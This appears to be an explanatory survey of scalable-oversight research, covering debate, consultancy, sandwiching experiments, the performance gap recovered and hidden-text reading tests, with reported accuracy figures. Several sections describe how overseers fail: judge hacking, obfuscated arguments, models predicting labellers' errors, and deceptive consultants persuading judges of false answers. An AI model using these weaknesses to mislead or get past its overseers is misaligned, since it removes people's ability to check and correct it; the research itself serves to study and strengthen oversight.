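# Stand-ins for the Human-Superhuman Capability Gap in Alignment Experiments

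## The gap that has to be simulated

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to supervise an AI system that is better at a task than its supervisor. It is needed because developers now train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to produce answers they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. A superhuman model, one that outperforms even the experts at a task, could give answers with faults that no rater notices, and training would then reinforce those faults.

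Researchers want to test remedies before anyone depends on them, but in most domains no superhuman model exists to test them on. So they study a smaller gap instead. They may ask a layperson to supervise a model that knows more medicine, or have a small model grade a large one. Such a setup is a stand-in for the gap between human overseers and a superhuman model, and any difference between the two is a disanalogy.

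The OpenAI paper *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what a person can still do. Some tasks a person can demonstrate, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. Others, such as a robot's backflip, a person cannot demonstrate but can recognise when done well. In a third, harder group, a person cannot judge the result even with an explanation attached, because the answer has a flaw too subtle to spot. Stand-ins for the capability gap are meant for studying this third group.

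### The marking problem

An oversight method for tasks that nobody can judge unaided is hard to test, because counting its right answers requires someone who knows them. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) points out that if developers had an independent source of truth, they would train on it directly and have no use for the method, but without one they cannot measure whether the method produced the truth.

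They get around this by starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know but the judge, the person or model that gives a verdict on an answer, does not. The experimenters withhold the correct answers (the ground truth), let the judge reach a verdict with the help of the method, and then compare the verdict with the ground truth. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) still work this way seven years later in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. At Google DeepMind, they train a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge, and use the answer key only to monitor training.

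Simulating the gap makes measurement possible, but it limits experimenters to tasks that somebody can already solve. They must then make the overseer ignorant, either by picking a weak one or by handicapping a strong one. Irving and Askell worry mostly that a scheme will pass an experiment and later fail. They expect alignment to get harder as systems advance, so they find a failure in the laboratory easier to believe than a success. They also think comparisons may generalize better than absolute scores. "Method A beats method B" might hold for future systems even where "method A finds the truth 90% of the time" does not.

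### Debate and consultancy

Many of the experiments test debate, a protocol in which two AI systems argue against each other before a judge. In the original version it runs like this:

1. Both systems see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human reads the exchange and decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
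5. One system's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each towards winning.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first system points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who had never thought about passports now knows the consideration that decides the choice, without having to read every argument for and against both places.

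The hope rests on a claim, which *AI Safety via Debate* presents as empirical, that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, honesty is the best way to win. The paper supports the claim with a mathematical analogy. Suppose a judge who can only add, subtract and test a single number for primality wants to know how many primes lie below some enormous number. One debater, Alice, states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which together imply the count for the upper half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and her opponent Bob says which. Alice then splits that half and gives the count for its lower part, and Bob again picks a false part. Each round halves the range, so for a number with a thousand binary digits, it takes about a thousand rounds to reduce the dispute to one number, which the judge checks. In general,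 with perfect players, a judge limited to quick computations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks a single system's answer can settle questions in NP, a class that computer scientists believe to be much smaller.

Real judges are people or language models, and real debaters do not play perfectly. Irving and Askell suspect that debate would bring judges above some threshold of ability closer to the truth and leave those below it more thoroughly misled. They offer this as intuition only, and say they do not know on which side people fall.

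Debate experiments also need a baseline. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) introduced consultancy, in which one AI system, or a person playing its part, argues for one answer before the judge. Experimenters usually assign the consultant the correct answer half the time and a wrong one the other half. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael calls consultancy the stand-in for RLHF, where the rater also hears from one side.

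When consultants are assigned the correct answer half the time, a judge who believes every consultant scores 50%, however good the underlying model is. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) object in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that this makes the baseline artificially weak, since it forces the model to defend answers it would not have given. They use open consultancy, where the model argues for its own answer. The same judge then scores as well as the model does, which can make the baseline much harder for debate to beat. Assigned consultancy, however, is closer to the case of a model that is trying to mislead. Debate's margin over consultancy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

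### Floor, ceiling and the share of the gap recovered

Raw accuracy says little about an oversight method, because some judges would have done well without it. Experimenters therefore want two reference scores. The floor is the score without the method under test, such as that of a judge working alone. The ceiling is the score with expert or ground-truth supervision. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, combine them into the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

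PGR = (score with the method − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In an invented case with a floor of 60, a ceiling of 90 and a score of 75 with the method, PGR is 15/30, or 0.5, so the method closed half the gap. A PGR of 0 means the method added nothing, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as perfect supervision. PGR is negative when the method makes performance worse.

PGR does not show how wide the gap was. In the invented case, an error of one point in measuring the score moves PGR by about 0.03, but with a ceiling of 62 the same error would move it by 0.5. Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the gap, but this was a gain of about two points, which they call small. Peak accuracy was 72.6% for training with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the answer key. Their floor is also the score from a rival training method, whereas Burns and colleagues use the weak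 supervisor's own score, so equal PGRs from the two studies would not mean the same thing. And because the ceiling comes from ground truth, nobody could calculate PGR for a task that is actually superhuman.

### From human debaters to capable models

The oldest of these experiments used a machine as the judge. In 2018, Irving and colleagues gave an image classifier only six pixels from each picture of a handwritten digit. The classifier identified 59.4% of the digits correctly, and 88.9% when two debating agents chose which pixels to reveal.

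No model in 2019 could hold a debate in natural language, so Irving and Askell proposed using people instead, with two human debaters before a human judge, to learn about the judge first. In their prototype, the debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge did not. The debaters drew rectangles to support their claims, and at the end each could reveal one pixel. The honest player won most of the informal games, but Irving and Askell did not trust the result, because a judge could expose the liar by demanding as many details as possible in fifteen seconds. That works on people because they lie badly at speed, and it might not work on an AI. The two also had experts in theoretical computer science debate before a lay judge. In the first of these debates, the judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest expert could not tell what the judge was thinking and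 never corrected the misunderstanding.

This led to a list of requirements that still describes most stand-ins. The experimenters must know the true answer, and the false one must look plausible to the judge. The debaters must know more than the judge, but the judge must be able to check some facts. The full proof must be too long to fit in the debate, or one side could write it out. Irving and Askell admit that these requirements are in tension, since a task must be neither too easy nor too hard.

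By 2021 language models could play the machine's part themselves. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed working with models that were already better than some people at some tasks. Her standard example was medical advice from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which had absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, along with a great deal of outdated and false material. The experiment would test whether people with no medical training could get reliable advice from the model without asking a clinician or opening a textbook. Clinicians would then judge the result. The approach is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. Unlike in the human debates, the knowledge and the unreliability both belong to a real model, so nobody has to act them out. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman,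 Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported a first, simplified version of the experiment, and Burns and colleagues later used small models in place of the non-experts.

### Seven features of the real gap

The value of a result from any of these designs depends on how much of the real situation the design preserves. The researchers who build stand-ins have themselves identified most of what the designs can leave out.

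1. The overseer lacks information. Irving and Askell count missing knowledge among the main reasons why people judge wrongly, and note that a question may call for more kinds of expertise than any one person has. A juror deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice, for instance, may know neither medicine nor law. An honest debater can cure this sort of ignorance by supplying the missing fact, provided that the judge has some way to check it.

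2. The overseer cannot follow the reasoning even when it is all in view. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, which its user can open and read without learning whether it is safe to run. Elasky and colleagues keep this apart from missing information, because here a helper has nothing hidden to reveal and must help the judge check what is already on the table. Debate has a known weakness at this point. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, summarise the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano identified in 2020: the dishonest side builds a long and complicated chain of argument, and the honest side can find no short and simple rebuttal.

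3. The overseer's errors are human and systematic. People who already believe a claim tend to wave through a weak argument for it. More judges of the same kind do not help, since, as Irving and Askell observe, a majority vote turns slightly bad judgments into worse ones. A small model in the human's place makes mistakes too, but Burns and colleagues concede that they may be mistakes of another type. There is some evidence for that from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, who found that debate made human judges more accurate and brought model judges no comparable gain in most settings. Kenton and colleagues offer a partial reply. If developers end up using each generation of models to judge the next, a model's errors are the ones that matter.

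4. The model can predict those errors. One that has read millions of product reviews could probably guess which false claim a hurried buyer will let pass. Burns and colleagues call this imitation saliency. A model that learns from faulty labels can fit them by learning the task, or by learning what the labeller would say. The latter is an easy route for a model with a detailed picture of the labeller, and today's large models have had far more practice with people than with the slips of some smaller model. An experiment with a small model as labeller may therefore look better than the real case would.

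5. The model's ability did not come from copying people. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned Go by playing against itself, and Irving and colleagues remark that nobody much weaker than the program can judge one of its moves. Language models, by contrast, have read countless examples of people answering exam questions, so it may be artificially easy to get such answers out of them. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage, and suspect that superhuman knowledge will be more latent and harder to elicit.

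6. Training rewards the model for exploiting the overseer. If a grader tends to accept confident answers, every round of training makes the answers more confident, whether or not they are right. Kenton and colleagues treat this as the central obstacle to long training against a weaker judge. Winning a judge's approval through its errors is known as judge hacking, and it takes no intent to deceive. Irving and Askell point out that a system trained on human verdicts may have no notion of truth apart from what people approve. An experiment that shows a judge the answers of a ready-made model measures how often the judge errs on ordinary answers, which can be much less often than on answers that training has shaped to get past it.

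7. Nobody can mark the answer. City planners with an AI's design for the best possible transit system have no key to hold it against. Kenton and colleagues add a practical consequence: without a key, developers cannot see when further training has begun to make a model worse, so they do not know when to stop. A stand-in that kept this feature in full would measure nothing, and every one of them gives it up. Experimenters can keep part of it by hiding the key from themselves while they develop a method. Burns and colleagues did so only in part. They checked their scores against ground truth many times as they refined their methods, but held back their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of their language tasks until the end.

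## Non-experts working with a model, marked by experts

Bowman and colleagues describe the three parties in Cotra's proposal. The model has most of the knowledge and skill the task needs, but does not reliably use them when simply asked. The non-experts understand the task and try in good faith to do it well, but they lack something it requires, which the experts have.

Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as some further training on good examples, would make it do the task well. They call it misaligned if it is capable but does the task badly when a user simply asks. A model can be misaligned in this sense without trying to deceive anyone. For example, GPT-3 would be misaligned if it recommended a discredited treatment even though its training data also included the research that discredited it.

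An experiment then runs like this:

1. The researchers choose a task on which the model does better than the non-experts and worse than the experts.
2. The non-experts try to make the model do the task reliably. They may question it, compare its answers, retrain it or have two copies of it debate. They may not take any help from experts, and that rules out anything experts have already written, such as a textbook.
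3. They stop when they believe that the model does the task well.
4. Only now do the experts come in. They mark the model's work and compare it with what the model does under their own careful supervision.
5. The researchers improve the protocol in the light of the marks and start again.

The fifth step is only for development. No experts will be able to report the mistakes when the model is superhuman, so the researchers want a protocol that non-experts can carry out correctly on the first attempt, across many tasks.

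Suppose they find one. People who know little medicine can now get expert-quality advice from a model that knows a lot of it. Doctors facing a model that knows more medicine than they do would be in the same position one step up, so the same protocol should let them get better work out of the model than they could do themselves. This inference needs at least five things to be true:

- The gain came from the protocol, and not from what the non-experts already knew.
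- The non-experts could tell when they had succeeded.
- The model in the experiment behaved like the one that the experts will face.
- The experts' marks were right.
- A layperson's ignorance of medicine is like a doctor's ignorance of something that nobody knows.

### A first attempt with ten people

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tested a simplified version of this setup. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. The researchers used two sets of four-option questions. MMLU consists mostly of practice questions for school, university and professional exams, many of which require specialist knowledge. QuALITY has questions about stories of around 5,000 words. An educated adult can answer these after reading the story, which takes 15 to 30 minutes, so the researchers gave participants only five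 minutes, too little to read it in full.

Ten people hired through the data-labelling company Surge AI took part, five for each question set. Each person answered 100 questions with help from a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant and then a different 100 alone.

The researchers left out one person from each group who beat the model, because for them there was no gap to study. Working alone, the one on MMLU scored 84%, while the other four averaged 57%, and the one on QuALITY scored 89%, while the others averaged 49%. Bowman and colleagues admit that leaving these people out makes it harder to see cases where the model's help does no good. Each result below therefore comes from four people.

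| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | QuALITY in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, votes pooled | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

For the best prompting method, the researchers had the model reason step by step twenty times and kept the reasoning that an automatic rater scored highest. People using the model scored about ten points higher than this on both MMLU and QuALITY. With the best-prompted model as the floor and the experts as the ceiling, people working with the model closed about 40% of the gap on MMLU and 37% on QuALITY. The MMLU ceiling of 90%, however, is only the dataset makers' guess at what a committee of experts would score.

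The participants developed their own methods. On MMLU they learned to trust the model on single facts and distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question and cleared the conversation between questions, because the model tended to stick to its earlier answers. On QuALITY they asked the model for quotations and searched the story for them.

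The non-experts' confidence grew more than their accuracy. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% alone to 80% with the model, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. The pooled vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions, and 81% of those answers were right.

Bowman and colleagues print one conversation that went wrong. The question was which style of leadership got the most work out of subjects in a 1939 experiment by Lewin, Lippitt and White. The participant followed good practice by asking about each option separately, in fresh conversations. The model wrongly told them that authoritarian leadership had produced the least work, and that involving followers in decisions raised their motivation. This sounds like something a psychologist would say. The participant chose democratic leadership, but the correct answer was authoritarian.

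### Where the gain came from

Two people who know different things can do better together than either would alone, even if neither has any skill at checking the other. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suspected that something like this had happened in Bowman's experiment, and reanalysed the data. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer, and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. A second batch of data from the same researchers showed the same pattern more strongly. This fits a simple strategy in which participants answer the question themselves if they know the answer and otherwise take the model's word. But hard questions would also produce longer conversations and more mistakes, so the pattern does not prove that participants used this strategy.

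A rough calculation shows how accurate this strategy could make the pairs. It assumes that people either know an answer or guess among the four options, and that they can tell which they are doing. To score 57.2% alone, they must know about 43% of the answers. If they leave the rest to a model that is right 57.2% of the time, the pair scores about 76% without anyone questioning the model or weighing its arguments. The real pairs scored 75.4%. For QuALITY the same calculation gives 72%, well below the real 76.8%, and there the participants could check the model's quotations against the story. Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy on QuALITY either.

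Filling in the gaps in a model's knowledge will stop working as models improve, because people will know less and less that the models don't. Recchia and colleagues therefore designed a study in which this strategy could hardly help. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar. GPT-3.5, the model they worked with, answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly. Participants could not look anything up. The instructions included the tactics that Bowman's participants had found useful.

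People alone got 55% right, a little above chance. After talking to the model they got 71%. Always accepting the model's answer would have got them 75%, a statistically significant difference. So people learned from the model but lost a little of the benefit by using their own judgment.

Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both options, which amounts to a one-round debate. This did not improve their accuracy overall, but it helped on the questions the model had got wrong, in an analysis the researchers had not planned.

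The researchers read all 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20, the model had simply switched to supporting the right answer. In 40, the participant had either noticed a contradiction in the model's answers or put together information from several lines of questioning. That is real oversight, but Recchia and colleagues point out that it depends on the model contradicting itself, as GPT-3.5 did. A model that deceived competently, or that held consistent but false beliefs, would give participants no contradictions to notice.

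### Research that made people surer

In real oversight, someone has to decide whether an answer is good enough to act on. Bowman's participants never had to do this because the interface showed them the right answer after every question, which the researchers list as a departure from the proper design. Recchia and colleagues' second study came closer to requiring this decision.

The participants were 106 British freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and gave a second estimate. They then spent about twenty minutes researching the question online, without other AI tools, and gave a final estimate. They knew that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 75% of the questions. Half the participants also got a list of research questions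 that GPT-4 had written for checking its own answer.

Participants who got the list scored 73% and the others 74%. The list may have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of its questions would point a non-expert in a useful direction. Neither group did better than the model alone.

The twenty minutes of research also made participants more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. This held in the second wave of the study, when participants earned a $15 bonus for each right answer. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use. But participants seem to have taken support for any one of the model's claims as support for its conclusion.

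Another ten people did the research without seeing an AI answer and scored 73% overall, as well as those who saw one. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who saw the AI's answer, and two others were among the worst. Ten people is a small sample, but this may mean that seeing the model's answer first lowers the scores of the best checkers as well as raising those of the weakest.

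This problem extends beyond question answering. Recchia and colleagues use the term "implicit consultancy" for cases where evaluators know or can guess what the model will claim before any protocol begins. An evaluator judging whether a powerful model is aligned knows the model will say it is, and has seen it be right about nearly everything else. Ideally, a debate judge would not know which side the model favours, but this may be hard to arrange outside the laboratory.

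### Judges with opinions of their own

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judges who already had firm views on the subject. They screened 650 people and kept 68, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges rated 121 claims as true or false, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The answer key came from a dataset whose makers had checked each claim against journal articles. GPT-4o, with access to sources, played either both debaters or a single consultant, who was randomly assigned to argue for a true or a false position. Judges could ask questions in every round.

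Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Judges with mainstream views accounted for most of the difference. Their accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% with debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% with a consultant. Sceptics reached 69.0% with debate and 64.3% with a consultant, a smaller gap that could be chance. In the final conference version of the paper, Rahman and colleagues add claims about climate change and report that debate led by four to ten percentage points across the two subjects.

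The consultancy data show how easily one articulate adviser can change people's minds. A consultant arguing for the truth persuaded an initially wrong judge 75% of the time, while a consultant arguing for a falsehood persuaded an initially correct judge 51% of the time. Truth had an advantage, but not a reliable one. Among judges with mainstream views, 60% gave in to the false argument.

Judges' confidence also matched outcomes better after debates than after consultancies. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and saying 50% every time gives 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. They were overconfident under both protocols, most of all when they claimed to be more than 80% sure.

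Carro and colleagues ran a larger version a year later, with 507 human judgments in five experiments and a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, as debater and consultant. The questions concerned ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. About half the judges started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Each person judged only one case so that nothing could carry over between debates. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy changed it little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The accuracy of a panel whose members cast weighted votes rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

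These are gains, but random guessing would get 50% on such questions. After two copies of a very knowledgeable model debated a matter of documented fact, lay judges picked the right side somewhat more often than not. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions the judges had not seen debated, from 50.6% to 58.4%, though this rise was not statistically significant in their own test.

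In both debate studies, the consultant argued for an assigned position, which is an easier baseline for debate to beat than open consultancy. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published experiment in which human judges using any oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy with a modern frontier model.

These experiments include the errors real people make, such as trusting a fluent explanation or finding evidence for what they already believe. A protocol that works despite these errors has passed an important test. But the participants were mostly online workers with minutes to spend on each question, not the people who would oversee a superhuman system. Trained overseers might do better, or they might only be more confident.

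### What expert marking takes for granted

Experts make mistakes too. In November 2023 David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions so that web searches would not help much. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, where guessing would score 25%, although they spent more than half an hour on average with unrestricted web access. People who had a PhD in the field or were working on one scored 65%, or 74% after discounting cases the experts later identified as faulty.

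Such a set suits sandwiching well because the gap between the two groups is wide and the non-experts cannot close it with a search engine. But it also shows that a specialist may disagree with the answer key on a quarter or more of the questions. If a non-expert with a good protocol got 85% right, a single expert's marks could be less reliable than the work being marked. Experimenters avoid this by using questions whose answers several people have checked. Recchia and colleagues had domain experts verify theirs, and Rahman and colleagues used published fact-checks.

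That is sensible, but it leaves out every question on which competent people disagree, such as whether a research plan is sound.

A layperson who lacks medical knowledge also differs from a doctor who lacks knowledge that nobody has, because the layperson's missing knowledge is written down. The model learned it from books and papers that explain it to people, and can repeat those explanations. Recchia's ten unaided researchers could find it too, and reached 73% using only a browser. An idea that nobody has had comes with no explanation that has worked on people before, and there is no textbook to check it against. Bowman and colleagues add that multiple-choice questions are common on the web, which makes their own experiment a case of pretraining leakage. The inference assumes that the two kinds of ignorance are alike. This seems to be its least secure assumption, and no sandwiching experiment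 can test it, because the experts would have to lack the knowledge too.

### How the window closes

Models score between non-experts and experts on a given set of questions only for a limited time. When GPQA was released, GPT-4 scored 39%, barely above the non-experts. *FrontierScience* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. By late 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a public leaderboard. Diamond is a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong. The 65% expert score that leaderboards usually quote comes from the full set, so experts would probably score higher on Diamond, but not by enough for a clear lead over the model.

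Once expert supervision no longer gives a better result than the model alone, the answer key still works, but the experiment no longer has an upper reference. A person who overrules a model that is right 96% of the time will usually be wrong, so the best protocol is to accept every answer without oversight. Recchia and colleagues cite Vaccaro and others (2024), who reviewed 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI that outperformed them typically did worse than the AI alone. A model at 96.3% also makes only about seven mistakes on the Diamond questions, too few to distinguish a good overseer from a lucky one. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated, according to its *GPQA Diamond* page.

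Newer sets leave more room:

- Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) has 161 tasks on interpreting scientific images. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 64% in November 2026.
- Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, report a best score of 12% on specialist work in fields such as chip design, law, biology and materials science.
- Humanity's Last Exam is a large set of very hard academic questions. By June 2026 the best scores that laboratories reported on it, with tools, were about 65%, in figures that the website AI Stats collects. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced it in its main index with a refined version of 1,000 questions.
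- Artificial Analysis also uses a private set of 40 hard problems from the physics test CritPt.

Even difficult problem sets can quickly become too easy for these experiments. FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, already has, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on it.

Sandwiching requires a question set on which the model has the knowledge but fails to deliver it, and a low score does not establish that. A model that scores 12% may lack the ability, which leaves a non-expert nothing to draw out. Researchers would also have to measure how laypeople and specialists score, as the GPQA paper did, before the next generation of models arrives.

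Researchers can keep the model's ability between that of the non-experts and the experts by using an old model, for as long as it remains available. Recchia and colleagues did this in 2025, when they paired people with 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that got a quarter of the questions wrong. But an older model is probably also less persuasive and easier to catch in a contradiction, so people who can oversee it may not be able to oversee a current one.

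## A text the judge may not read

Sandwiching requires a model whose knowledge falls between that of laypeople and experts, and models soon outgrow that range. Hiding a document from the judge creates a gap that lasts longer. Even a strong model cannot answer a question about why a character left home if it has never seen the story. Researchers can therefore use the same strong model as debater and judge, and give the text only to the debater.

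Most of these experiments use QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues gave to people under time pressure. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired writers to read texts of 1,500 to 6,000 words, mostly old science fiction, and write four-option questions designed to be hard to answer by skimming. They tested the questions on one group of readers with unlimited time and another with 40 seconds to search the text and five more to answer. The hard subset, about half of the 6,737 questions, consists of those that most of the timed readers got wrong. On these, a vote among three people who had read the whole text was right 89.1% of the time.

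For a debate, researchers usually cut the four options to two, the correct answer and the wrong one that readers found most tempting. Each debater gets the story and one answer to defend. The judge gets only the question, the two answers and the debate. Debaters may quote from the story, and a simple program checks each quotation. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) uses a program that ignores capitalization and punctuation but otherwise requires an exact match. It labels each quotation verified or unverified, and the judge's instructions are to trust only the verified ones.

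For example, in an invented story, Oda runs a mining station on a distant moon, and one night she switches off its radio beacon. Two debaters disagree about why. One must argue that she was hiding from raiders, the other that she was saving power.

The debater for saving power quotes what Oda tells her brother, "It was the batteries," and a line in which a navy patrol has already driven the raiders away. The program finds the first quotation in the story and verifies it. It does not find the second, because the debater made it up. The judge ignores the patrol but still has Oda's own word that she was saving power. The other debater then quotes the next sentence of the story, "He had always been easy to lie to." The judge correctly picks the raiders after seeing about a dozen words of a five-thousand-word story.

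A consultant assigned to the wrong answer would have stopped at the batteries. The judge could have asked for more quotations but could not have known that the decisive sentence existed.

### Two studies in which arguments did not help

The first experiments with QuALITY used people in every role and only partly hid the story from the judges. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 professional writers each argued for an answer in at most 500 characters and picked one to three supporting passages. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large for a wrong answer because wrong answers are harder to defend. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds to decide and could look through the whole story in that time.

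On about half of the questions, the wrong option had tempted both hurried and careful readers. Judges with only the story got 68.0% of these right. Those who also saw the selected passages got 73.3%, and adding the arguments did not improve on this (71.7%). In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the workers said they had come to distrust the arguments and ignore them.

One possible reason was that neither writer could answer the other. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments, chose the better half of 32 trial judges and gave them five minutes. Judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with the story and the passages, and 72.2% when they also read the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers changed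 the bonuses to encourage judges to abstain if unsure, the arguments still made no reliable difference.

In the second study, even the judges who saw no arguments had passages that writers on both sides had chosen. The study therefore tested whether written arguments help judges who already have good quotations and a quick look at the text, and it found no sign that they do.

### Hiding the whole story

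Michael and colleagues suspected that the quick look was the problem, because a judge who can skim may learn more from the story than from the debaters. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* they hid the story except for what the debaters quoted, and let the judge ask questions and keep the debate going. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. In each round a debater could write 750 characters, of which 250 could be quotation.

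A judge who could go on forever would end up reading the whole story, so the researchers charged for time. After each round the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The judge's final score was

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% at the start and stops there scores −1. One who continues three times and ends at 90% for the correct answer scores about −0.30, while one who ends at 90% for the wrong answer scores about −3.47. The rule rewards judges for stating their real confidence and for stopping when another round is unlikely to tell them much.

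Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). The debaters' ratings of the questions suggest that a perfect judge would have been right about 92.5% of the time, because some of the official answers were doubtful. Debate closed 80% of the gap between the 50% floor and that ceiling. Debates also took fewer rounds and revealed less of the story, 3.5% on average against 5.8% for consultancies. The average score was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies. Under this scoring rule, judges in consultancies would have done better on average by answering 50% at the start.

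The researchers ran the same comparison with the 2023 version of GPT-4 in place of the human debaters. Judges did about equally well in both formats, choosing the right answer in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving them. When it defended the wrong answer as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time, more often than when it defended the right one. When human consultants defended the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time. Michael and colleagues conclude that debate becomes more useful as models get better at arguing and deceiving. That fits the data, but they added the consultancies and the GPT-4 debaters months after the first debates, and the set of participants changed over that time.

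### Better debaters, better judges?

For debate to work on future models, judges should become more accurate as debaters get better at winning. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) reported an early test with versions of Claude 2. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's. Reinforcement learning rewarded arguments that persuaded the judge, while the judge learned from the correct answers. During training, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%.

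A second judge, trained on the same questions without the arguments, stayed at about 67% accuracy, so it could do much better than chance from the wording of the questions and answers alone. The arguments therefore added about 11 points by the end. But the judge that saw arguments was not clearly more accurate with stronger debaters, which Radhakrishnan attributed to the limits of the models of the time.

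Khan and colleagues found this effect a few months later. To make a debater more persuasive without training it, they had it write several versions of each argument, 16 in the main experiments. Another model, which like the judge could not see the story, picked the version most likely to convince a judge. They entered 20 such debaters in a tournament and rated them from their wins and losses, as in chess. Then they had each debater argue against a copy of itself. The judge found the right answer more often when the debaters had higher ratings. More persuasive debaters were better at defending both right and wrong answers, but the improvement was larger for right answers.

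Consultants showed the opposite pattern. The more persuasive they were, the less accurate the judge became, because they improved most at defending wrong answers.

| Accuracy (%) in Khan and colleagues' study | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | People as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48 | 60 |
| Consultancy | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |

GPT-4 Turbo scored 92.5% when it could read the story itself, so debate closed roughly 60% of its gap. The 21 human judges were also good at knowing when they were right. In debates where they could not question the debaters, they were at least 75% confident on about two thirds of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. An overseer who can set doubtful cases aside could use the judges' confidence to decide which verdicts to accept.

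The result matters because a debater's win rate can be measured without an answer key. Developers could keep improving debaters by that measure after the answers had become too hard to check, and hope that accuracy also improved. That would work only if the trend continued, and the evidence for it here comes from 2023 models and one kind of question.

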